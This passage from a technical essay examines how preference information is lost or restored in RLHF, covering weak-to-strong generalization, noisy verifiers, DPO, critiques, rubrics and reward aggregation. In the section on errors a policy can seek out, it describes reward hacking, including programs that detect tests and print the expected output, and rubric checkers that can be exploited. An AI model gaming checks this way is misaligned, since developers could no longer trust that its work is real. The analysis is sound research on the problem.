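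This kind of evidence is about facts concerning the model and its answers, and a lost preference is harder to recover. Suppose the pretrained model's tendency to be candid was evidence of what people generally want, and reward training happened to reverse it. The policy may still write a candid review when asked, but the preference for candour then comes from the request, because the policy no longer expresses it.

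## Does weak-to-strong generalization refute the argument?

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong pretrained model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than those labels. This refutes the version of the information-loss argument that says a trained model can never be more accurate than its supervisor. It is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits information rather than accuracy. A student can be more accurate than its teacher using only the information in the teacher's labels and its own pretraining.

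### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model, the teacher, in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best performance it could reach, which they call the strong ceiling.

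Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The language tasks were 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess task, a model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward-modelling task, it had to predict which answers people preferred, using the data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

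| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Best additional method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn | Higher, especially for large students |
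| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences | About 10 to 20 points higher |

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its teacher. It adds a second target to the usual one:

(1 − α) · CE(student, teacher's label) + α · CE(student, student's own verdict).

CE is cross-entropy, which is high when the student gives a low probability to the target. The student's own verdict is its current probability rounded to yes or no, and the weight α rises to as much as 0.75 during training. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off for rounding so that half of each batch comes out as yes. This uses the fact that the datasets had about as many yes answers as no answers, which the teacher's labels need not reflect. The trick suits classification with few possible answers, and the large gains were on the language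 tasks.

Reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, had by far the worst results. If a teacher predicts people's choices correctly 60% of the time and the ceiling model does so 75% of the time, a student that recovers a tenth of the gap gets 61.5%. Training models of intermediate size did not help here either. Students recovered 30% to 40% of the gap even when the researchers combined the extra training on answers with stopping at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking against the correct labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

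### What later experiments add

Other groups have found the same effect on other tasks. *weak to strong*, a blog post from the open-source research group EleutherAI, reports consistent gains on 21 language datasets with a small Qwen teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Of the training changes the group tried, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the experiment to multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. Students trained on a weak model's imperfect attempts beat the weak model and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance.

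Two further papers study how to limit the damage from wrong labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that strong students fit their teachers' wrong answers to maths problems. Discarding those answers only partly helps, because the remaining questions can be of lower quality and leave the student weak on hard problems. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the student can already answer, so that the teacher's labels don't have to override what the student knows. A classifier trained on only one set of science questions still worked to some degree on reading comprehension, common sense and maths.

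Results for reward models are mixed. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) used teachers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and students with 8 billion, from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained each pair on six public datasets of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness. With plain training, the student beat its teacher in nine of the twelve cases, and the difference ranged from −3.1 to +4.9 percentage points. The confidence loss did better than plain training in six cases and worse in the other six.

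When the gap is small, the difference in accuracy is more informative than the fraction of the gap recovered. One student in these results recovered 1,537.5% of the gap, but its ceiling model was less than 0.1 points better than its teacher, so the student beat the teacher by only about 1.2 points.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative, and each label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. From pretraining, the student recognises nine of the reviews as alike, because they all damn a film with faint praise. It therefore gives all nine the same label, and the one that fits the teacher's labels best is the majority's. The majority is right with probability

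Σ C(9,k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(9−k), summed from k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90,

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of nine. The teacher is right 70% of the time and the student 90%. With 25 similar reviews, the student would be right about 98% of the time.

The student creates no information. If faint praise was equally likely beforehand to count as positive or negative, one label gives about 0.12 bits of information about which it is, and nine labels together give about 0.64 bits. The student's answer gives only about 0.53 bits, because it is the same whether the labels split 5–4 or 9–0.

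Pretraining lets the student group similar reviews. A student that treated the nine reviews as unrelated would have only one label for each and could do no better than 70%. Knowing that the reviews are alike doesn't by itself show whether faint praise is positive or negative, but it lets the student use all nine labels to answer that one question.

The vote works because the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the teacher is right about every short review and wrong about every long one, and that 30% of reviews are long. The teacher's accuracy is still 70%. If the student groups reviews by their use of faint praise and ignores length, most labels in each group are right, and the student learns to label the long reviews correctly too. If the student also groups reviews by length, all nine labels in a group of long reviews are wrong. The student then learns to give faint praise the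 opposite label in long reviews, and more labels from the same teacher would reinforce this mistake.

A student that can recognise more patterns can do worse, because it may also learn the teacher's errors. A teacher model gives the same label whenever it sees the same review, so its errors are patterns that a student could in principle learn, even if they look random. Burns and colleagues point out that if a student had unlimited examples and could represent the teacher's behaviour exactly, fitting the labels would lead it to copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

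Students seem to learn the intended task before they learn the teacher's errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before one pass through the data ended. Stopping training at the peak raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 points for reward modelling and 15 for the language tasks. Larger students also agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

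Burns and colleagues then changed the errors while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. In one test, the student was a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations for 23,000 science questions. The student could use all the activations and the teacher only some of them, so the student could reproduce any rule the teacher followed. The student hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

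Burns and colleagues also made the teacher's answer trivial to copy by stating it in a sentence added to each question. On average, students then recovered 0.2% of the gap with plain training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. Future models may easily predict people's mistakes because they learn from text that people wrote. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their main results may be too optimistic about human supervision.

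### What the theories assume

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a general version of the voting argument. Two examples are neighbours if a good student should treat them alike, as with a review and its paraphrase. In pseudo-label correction, the student fixes the teacher's wrong labels. If a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours and the student treats neighbours alike, it cannot fit the wrong label without contradicting the right ones. In coverage expansion, the student labels cases that the teacher left out. For example, a teacher might label only reviews that contain "wonderful" or "dreadful", and the student might extend those labels to similar reviews that contain neither word.

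Both results assume that the student gives most neighbouring examples the same answer, and that the correctly labelled examples are neighbours of enough of the others. The second assumption fails if the teacher mislabels every long review and the student represents long reviews as similar only to each other, because the mislabelled reviews then have no correctly labelled neighbours.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to its misfit, which is how far its predictions remain from the teacher's after training. With errors measured as average squared differences, they prove that

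student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The proof is geometric. The student chooses the prediction rule closest to the teacher's from a convex set, which contains every blend of any two of its rules. If the set also contains the true rule, the lines from the student's rule to the teacher's and to the true one meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher's rule to the true one is then at least the squared distance from the teacher's to the student's plus the squared distance from the student's to the true one.

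For example, suppose two reviews both deserve a score of 1, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.5. The student must give both the same score, and the closest fit to the teacher's scores is 0.7. The teacher's mean squared error is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13, and the student's is 0.09. The difference, 0.04, equals the misfit.

If the true scores were 1 and 0.4, the true rule would lie outside the student's set, because the two reviews would deserve different scores. The teacher's error would be 0.01, while the student's would still be 0.09. The misfit is 0.04 in both examples, so a student's disagreement with its teacher is evidence of improvement only if the student can represent the true rule. A reward model that cannot distinguish candid answers from flattering ones would disagree with a teacher that can, and would be less accurate as a result.

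Charikar and colleagues also assume that the student finds the exact best fit, and that training changes only a simple final layer on top of fixed pretrained features. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification and to some non-convex sets of rules, but adds an error term. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies the course of training, with a linear network as the teacher and a two-layer network as the student. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement, much as Burns and colleagues observed.

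*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that if the teacher's labels are biased within the groups that matter, a student trained on them does not converge to the right answer, however many labels it receives. Mixing in a second biased source generally doesn't help either, because the two biases need not cancel.

### Accuracy and information

These experiments refute the claim that a student can't be more accurate than its supervisor. Even if the label on any one review has only a 70% chance of being right, a student can learn the rule behind the labels very accurately from thousands of them.

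Weak-to-strong results don't refute the data-processing inequality, because accuracy is an average over single labels and the inequality is about all the labels together. The student also starts with pretrained weights, and the corrected bound counts the information in them separately. Burns and colleagues found signs of how much those weights already held. For the largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt was competitive with full training on many of the language tasks. Five examples can hardly teach a model a new ability, but they can select one it already has.

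Training on weak labels also made this knowledge easier to extract. The researchers used correct labels to fit a linear probe to the model's final activations, and the probe averaged 72% accuracy. Training the model on the weak labels before fitting the probe raised accuracy to 78%. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. In Xu and colleagues' terms, training on the weak labels increased the usable information about the correct answers.

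Some of this success may depend on the models having read human answers to similar questions. To test this, Burns and colleagues used vision models that had learned from images without labels. The teacher, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. Its best student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when the same student model was trained on correct labels. Pretraining can therefore supply a useful grouping even when the pretraining data doesn't include the answers.

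In all of these experiments, the labels contained some evidence for the distinction the student learned. The length-only reward model's scores contain no evidence about whether Ann wants candour, so averaging a thousand of them would not help.

### When noisy rewards still work

The voting example has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study an automatic checker that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 and sometimes makes mistakes. Let FN be the probability that it rejects a right answer, and FP the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference is

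J = 1 − FN − FP.

Under GRPO, if there are only two kinds of answer, right and wrong, the share of wrong ones, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the step size and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. At J = 0, the rewards push in neither direction. If the policy never writes a right answer to begin with, p is 1 and stays there whatever J is.

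When the checker makes each kind of mistake 30% of the time, like the teacher in the voting example, J is 0.4. Both methods stop working when each error rate reaches 50%.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against a set of tests and flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

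| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of its correct programs. At J = −0.1, the model lost almost all of its ability. The length limit may have caused part of that collapse. The training software gives no reward to answers that exceed the limit, so if the failing model wrote longer programs, the software would have rejected more correct ones and J would have fallen further.

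According to the theory, when J is above 0, noise affects only the speed of learning, so every run should eventually reach the same accuracy. At J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker. The experiment doesn't test this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. A KL penalty turns the sharp threshold into a gradual change without moving it. The share of wrong answers then settles below the reference policy's if J is positive and above it if J is negative.

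This threshold also applies to the omissions discussed earlier. If "right" means the style that Ann wants, a reward model whose scores don't depend on candour rewards right and wrong answers equally often, so J is 0. A model that rewards the wrong style more often has a negative J. The coin-toss rewards that Shao and colleagues used also had a J of 0, but Qwen models still improved under them because of clipping. Rad and colleagues leave clipping out because its effect is negligible when steps are small.

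Developers who know a checker's error rates can try to correct for them. The standard correction replaces each reward r with (r − FP)/J, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two corrections based on error rates, and both improved training, whether the errors were artificial or real. They also describe an appeals procedure that estimates how often the checker rejects right answers. An appeal adds information because it rechecks an answer by some other means.

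### Errors that a policy can seek out

In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, each flip was independent, so the same program could pass on one occasion and fail on the next. Over many attempts, the errors averaged out and the average reflected the underlying test results. A frozen reward model always gives a particular answer the same score, so if it overrates an answer because of an invented citation, scoring that answer repeatedly won't average out the error.

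*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Systematic errors are the only ones a policy can learn to trigger.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right programs and 5% of ordinary wrong ones. It also accepts every program that detects the tests and prints the expected output without solving the problem. At first, the policy writes 50% right programs, 49% ordinary wrong ones and 1% cheating ones. The checker accepts about 7% of all wrong programs, so J is about 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83, which looks safe. But a cheating program always earns 1, while a right one earns 0.9 on average, so the policy with the highest average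 reward writes only cheating programs. The checker accepts every wrong program from that policy, so J falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

Whether a KL penalty prevents this depends on its strength, β. The policy starts out writing one cheating program for every 50 correct ones. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes about one for every 18, but at β = 0.01 it writes about 440 cheating programs for every correct one. The standard correction for noise wouldn't help, because it applies the same formula to every reward, so cheating programs still get the higher reward. A short training run might still avoid the problem if the policy rarely cheats and so seldom receives the extra reward.

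The same error does far less harm in weak-to-strong training. Suppose a student learns to judge programs from this checker's labels, and 1% of the programs in its training set cheat. If it copies the checker's mistake about them, it loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy on similar programs. The student has no influence over its training set, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning writes the programs that the checker scores next. A reward model can therefore recover most of the performance gap and still have a flaw that optimisation exploits. Burns and colleagues did not train policies against their reward models, and they list the effect of doing so as an open question.

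Optimisation can also lead the policy to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Le and colleagues measured part of this problem by testing reward models on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. With plain weak-to-strong training, the students were on average 1.0 points below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on the others. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall would have remained with correct labels, because the datasets differed in their prompts, answers and raters.

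The shortfall shrank when training penalised the student for moving its internal numbers away from the pretrained model's. In one test, this penalty raised a Llama student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 1.5 points to 8.2, which is consistent with ordinary training having damaged useful pretrained knowledge. But with Qwen models and the same two datasets, the student finished 2.6 points behind its teacher.

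## What can training signals other than the reward model put back?

Few current training runs meet the information-loss argument's premise that preferences reach the policy only through a reward model's scores. In 2025 and 2026, developers of large models combined reward models with programs that run the policy's code, judges that look for unsupported claims, written principles, and extra training on hand-picked text, often in a single run. Each addition could convey a preference that the reward model missed.

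If S is a second training signal, the chain rule gives

I(V;R,S) = I(V;R) + I(V;S|R).

The last term is the information that S adds to the scores. Like side information in the initial weights, it raises the limit on what the policy can learn. The term is 0 if S only repeats what R contains. In the length-and-candour example, a second reward model that records only the preferred length adds nothing, but asking Ann whether she wants candour adds 1 bit, which brings the total to the 2 bits in V.

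Many signals provide partly overlapping information. Suppose a reward model's scores indicate Ann's taste for candour correctly 90% of the time, which provides 0.53 bits of information about it. A second signal with the same error rate adds only 0.21 bits if its errors are independent of the first signal's, and nothing if it always makes the same errors.

### Demonstrations and pretraining text

A demonstration is an example answer that the policy learns to imitate. It displays every property of a good answer, including ones nobody thought to score. If Ann writes a few reviews in her preferred style, the policy can learn her taste for candour by imitating them, even though the reward model scores only length. Demonstrations from hired writers reflect those writers' habits and the instructions they were given, so they help only with preferences that Ann shares.

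In the plain recipe, the policy learns from demonstrations before reward training starts, and reward training can then undo what it learned. Developers can guard against this by continuing to train on text while they train on rewards. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT in 2022, after reward training had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. The policy trained to maximise

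E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(text)],

where "text" is a passage from the pretraining data and γ is the weight of the extra term.

The initial weights were already trained on such text, so the extra term mostly preserves information and adds little. It preserves flattery as well as candour, in whatever proportions the text contains them. Some developers now use hand-picked examples for this term, which can add information because the selection reflects what the people choosing them consider good.

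### Using the comparisons directly

Developers can also add DPO's loss to reward training, so that the human comparisons, D, reach the policy without passing through the reward model. Since the reward model learns about V only from D, the chain rule gives

I(V;D|R) = I(V;D) − I(V;R).

The direct route can therefore restore exactly the information lost in fitting the reward model, but not information that the comparisons lacked, such as the stakes in the Pell Grant example or the errors that never appeared in the installation log.

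Whether direct training leads to a better policy depends on other factors too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, the source of the earlier example of a reward model discarding a distinction, also compares the two methods in other situations. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judges each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the ideal policy? | Result |
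|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | Two-step training is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

In the second row, two-step training learns the true reward, then finds the best available policy. DPO looks for the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may be a different one. In the last row, the methods tie if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same score differences.

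With limited data, two-step training can be more accurate than DPO even when both models can represent the truth. The paper constructs a task in which the true reward for the first of two words depends on only k of d features. A policy choosing that word must also account for what may follow, so its task is more complicated than scoring. Leaving out constants, the reward model's error after n comparisons is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least d/n. For k = 10, d = 10,000 and n = 20,000, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.5. With the same k and d, they no longer show a difference between the methods beyond about a million comparisons.

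The paper concludes that policies are more likely than reward models to be too limited, so the case that favours DPO should be the less common one. Its experiments used GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters. The researchers weakened the reward model by training only its last layers, and the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. The results matched the theory when only one of the two was weak. However, the direct method in these tests learned from labels based on the true reward, including labels for the policy's new answers. Developers using human comparisons would have to pay people to label those answers.

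### Critiques in words

A written critique can identify what is wrong with an answer, whereas a low score only indicates that something is wrong. If Ann writes "you're being too nice about this poem", her comment supplies the bit of information that the length-only scores lack.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways of training on critiques. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered a question, a much larger Qwen model criticised the answer, and the Llama model tried again. In the first method, the Llama model also learned to give the revised answer straight away. In the second, it learned to predict the critique, using the objective

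reward over both attempts − λ · (error in predicting the critique),

where λ is a weight. The table gives results for the model's first attempt, with no critique available.

| Training | Logic puzzles solved | MATH-500 problems solved | Story score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.2 |
| Rewards only | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.8 |
| Rewards, with critiques in the prompt for the second attempt | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.4 |
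| Rewards, plus learning from revised answers | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.8 |
| Rewards, plus predicting critiques | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.4 |

Putting critiques in the prompt did not improve first attempts on these tasks, although on another puzzle it raised accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%. The model could use the critique to revise its answer without learning to do better the first time. Learning from revised answers worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

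These gains don't show whether a critic can restore lost preferences. The answer to a logic puzzle follows from the question, and the critic, a far more capable model, could contribute its own reasoning. An AI critic with no information about Ann could not supply her preference for candour, however detailed its comments.

Developers can also lose a critique's content by turning it into a score. Song and colleagues make this objection to a method that converts critiques into rewards for individual passages. *More Than a Score* (2026) reviews other methods that use critiques only to revise answers and leave the weights unchanged. With these methods, Ann would get a more candid review this time, but the policy would not have learned her taste.

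### Rubrics and the problem of adding up marks

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses 7 to 20 criteria for each question. An essential fact or safety check has a weight of 5, important reasoning 3 or 4, an optional extra 1 or 2, and a common mistake −1 or −2. For a question about kidney stones, one essential criterion is identifying the most sensitive type of scan. A rubric could also include candour, if its author knew that the user wanted it.

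Rubrics can omit things too. In experiments on medical questions, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training against a rubric raised coverage of its criteria by 17.7 percentage points but lowered performance on physicians' criteria by 8.2. Those figures came from an AI judge related to the one used in training. With a different judge, the gain was 5.5 points and the loss was 28.1. The model that checks the criteria can also discard distinctions that the rubric contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases where a criterion had two required parts and the checker marked it as met when the answer contained only one.

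Even accurate marks can lose information when a developer adds them up. An answer that omits an essential fact worth 5 gets the same total as one that includes it but omits five optional touches worth 1 each. The problem already arises with two marks, here for accuracy and friendliness:

| Answer | Accurate | Friendly | Sum | Friendliness counts only if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and friendly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
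| Accurate but curt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but friendly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and curt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate but curt answer, (1, 0), and the wrong but friendly one, (0, 1), have the same sum, so they form a tie set, although most people would prefer the accurate one.

In the last column, one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold, a rule that *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends for cases like this. The rule breaks the tie between those two answers but creates a new one between the two wrong answers, so the policy has no incentive to be friendly when it is wrong. Neither mark shows that accuracy matters more, so the developer supplies that information by choosing the rule.

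Doubling the weight on accuracy would also break the tie and give all four answers different totals. But Liu and colleagues found that policies often learn to maximise whichever reward is easiest to obtain, almost regardless of the weights. Policies trained with the threshold rule did better on the objective the developers had put first.

Adding two signals can even cancel information that both contain. Suppose one reward model always gets the user's taste for candour right and another always gets it backwards. Each gives 1 to the review it favours and 0 to the other. Both reviews then total 1 whatever the user wants, so the sum carries 0 bits about the user's taste for candour, although each signal alone carries 1 bit.

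GRPO compresses the totals further by subtracting the group's average from each answer's total and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. A pair of answers with totals of 0 and 1 therefore gets the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, as a pair with totals of 0 and 2. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that adding rewards before this step discards all information about the trade-offs between them.

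Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately and add the results. Models trained this way did better than those trained with ordinary GRPO at using software tools, solving maths problems and writing code. On AIME competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than with GRPO.

But separate normalisation doesn't always keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart. If these are the only two answers in a group, the first reward gives them advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, and the second gives them −0.71 and +0.71. With equal weights, each answer's advantages sum to 0. The advantages also cancel with equal weights in a group of three answers where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1, although Liu and colleagues present this group as a case where their method preserves the difference.

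They no longer cancel if one reward is rarer in the group. Suppose four answers earn (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Before a final rescaling, the first gets an advantage of 0.63 and the next two get 0.37 each. The method favours the rarer achievement, even if people care more about the other one.

Developers can avoid adding scores by giving each signal its own loss, as Song and colleagues do with critiques. Training still sums the resulting weight updates, but predicting the words "this is wrong" and "this is curt" requires the policy to tell the two faults apart. Developers can also include the separate scores in the prompt during training, so that the policy learns to write each kind of answer on request. Whoever makes the request then has to choose between them.

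### Mixing a second signal with human preferences

In Rodriguez Dominguez's theory, an added signal can lower the minimum error. The experiments testing this combined scores from a reward model trained on human preferences with a second score. They measured how often the better of two answers received the higher combined score, but did not involve training a policy.

In the first experiment, small reward models learned from 1,000 human comparisons. The second score was based on the probability that TinyLlama, a small language model, assigned to each answer. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 45.8% with the smallest reward model and from 44.1% to 46.5% with the largest.

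All these figures are below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Reversing every choice of the smallest reward model would have raised its accuracy to about 60%. Mixing random numbers into a score that does worse than chance would also tend to move its accuracy towards 50%, so these gains are weak evidence that TinyLlama added information about people's preferences. The combined figures are also the best from several mixing weights. After training on 8,000 comparisons, all three reward models did slightly better without the second score.

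A second experiment used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. The reward model picked the right one 69.6% of the time. Checking the final answer against the known solution identified it every time, which was guaranteed because the experiment used the same check to define the better solution. The results for weighted sums of the two scores are more informative. With equal weights, the sum favoured the right solution in 98.3% of pairs. When the reward model had three quarters of the weight, this fell to 86.8%, because the reward model's score outweighed the correct check in about one pair in eight.

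The most extreme case involved pairs of Python programs. Running the programs identified the correct one in every pair, but combining this result with the reward model's score gave an accuracy of 48.1%, the same as the reward model alone. Rodriguez Dominguez blames the step that put the two scores on a common scale, which he says removed the difference between passing and failing programs.

That explanation needs an additional assumption. Half the programs passed and half failed, so putting all of them on a common scale would turn a pass into +1 and a fail into −1, and the check would still have a large effect. That effect would disappear if the correct and incorrect programs were scaled in separate batches, because every program in a batch would then have the same result. Whatever the cause, the combined score lost the check's signal, which was perfect on its own.

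### A reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, a method that also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. After each round of policy training, R2M pairs the highest-scoring answer in each group, as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected. It uses these pairs to update a small part of the reward model without new human labels.

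On a test set from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated, the original reward model picked the preferred answer 72.3% of the time. After R2M training, accuracy was 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with a Llama policy. The Llama policy also improved, as its win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, show:

| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 30.2% |
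| Scoring layer retrained on its own labels | 31.8% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 26.4% |
| R2M | 38.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states introduce "valuable new information". The comparison with noise is evidence that they contain something useful to the reward model, but it does not show that this is new information about what people want.

The hidden states depend only on the answer and the policy's current weights. As in the analysis of the training loop, those weights are a function of the original reward model, the initial weights and the training noise. If the noise is independent of people's preferences, someone who has the reward model and the initial weights learns nothing more about V from the hidden states.

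The reward model does not have the policy's initial weights. Both policies were instruction-tuned models, already trained to give answers people like, so their hidden states may contain information about common preferences that the reward model missed. R2M could bring this information into the scores, where reward training can act on it. The hidden states also show how the policy is changing, and may represent properties of an answer in a form that is easier to score. Repeating the experiment with hidden states from a model that had only been pretrained would help separate these explanations.

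### Choices that developers make

People influence training even when a single frozen reward model provides all the scores, because developers read the policy's answers, change the settings and decide which version to release. Choosing one of 16 saved checkpoints can add at most 4 bits, just as choosing one of eight policies can add at most 3. If developers train once for each combination of four values of β and eight random seeds, and save 16 checkpoints from each run, choosing one of the resulting 512 policies can add at most 9 bits.

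How much of this information concerns candour depends on the checkpoints and on how developers choose between them. If half the checkpoints lean towards candid reviews and half towards flattering ones, a user who reads samples from each can convey one bit about candour by picking a favourite. If every checkpoint is equally flattering, the user's choice cannot make the released policy more candid. If developers take the checkpoint with the highest reward, the choice adds no information, because it depends only on scores that the policy was already training on.

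The choice of prompts can have a similar effect. Suppose developers notice too much flattery and add prompts to which the policy's short answers are usually candid. Rewarding short answers then makes candid ones more common too. Developers also often select prompts for difficulty, but that selection mainly reflects what the policy can do and need not add information about people's preferences.

Developers also revise the rewards after seeing how a policy behaves. A developer who finds that a policy has become friendlier but less accurate might introduce the threshold rule that Liu and colleagues describe. That priority comes from the developer's reaction to the policy's answers, since the original scores did not contain it.

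These choices provide much less information than thousands of human comparisons, but they can add information that the comparisons missed, because people are judging how the policy behaves after training. The choices reflect the preferences of the people who make them, or of the users they consult. A team that prefers candour could test every checkpoint carefully and still release one that suits Ann but not Ben.
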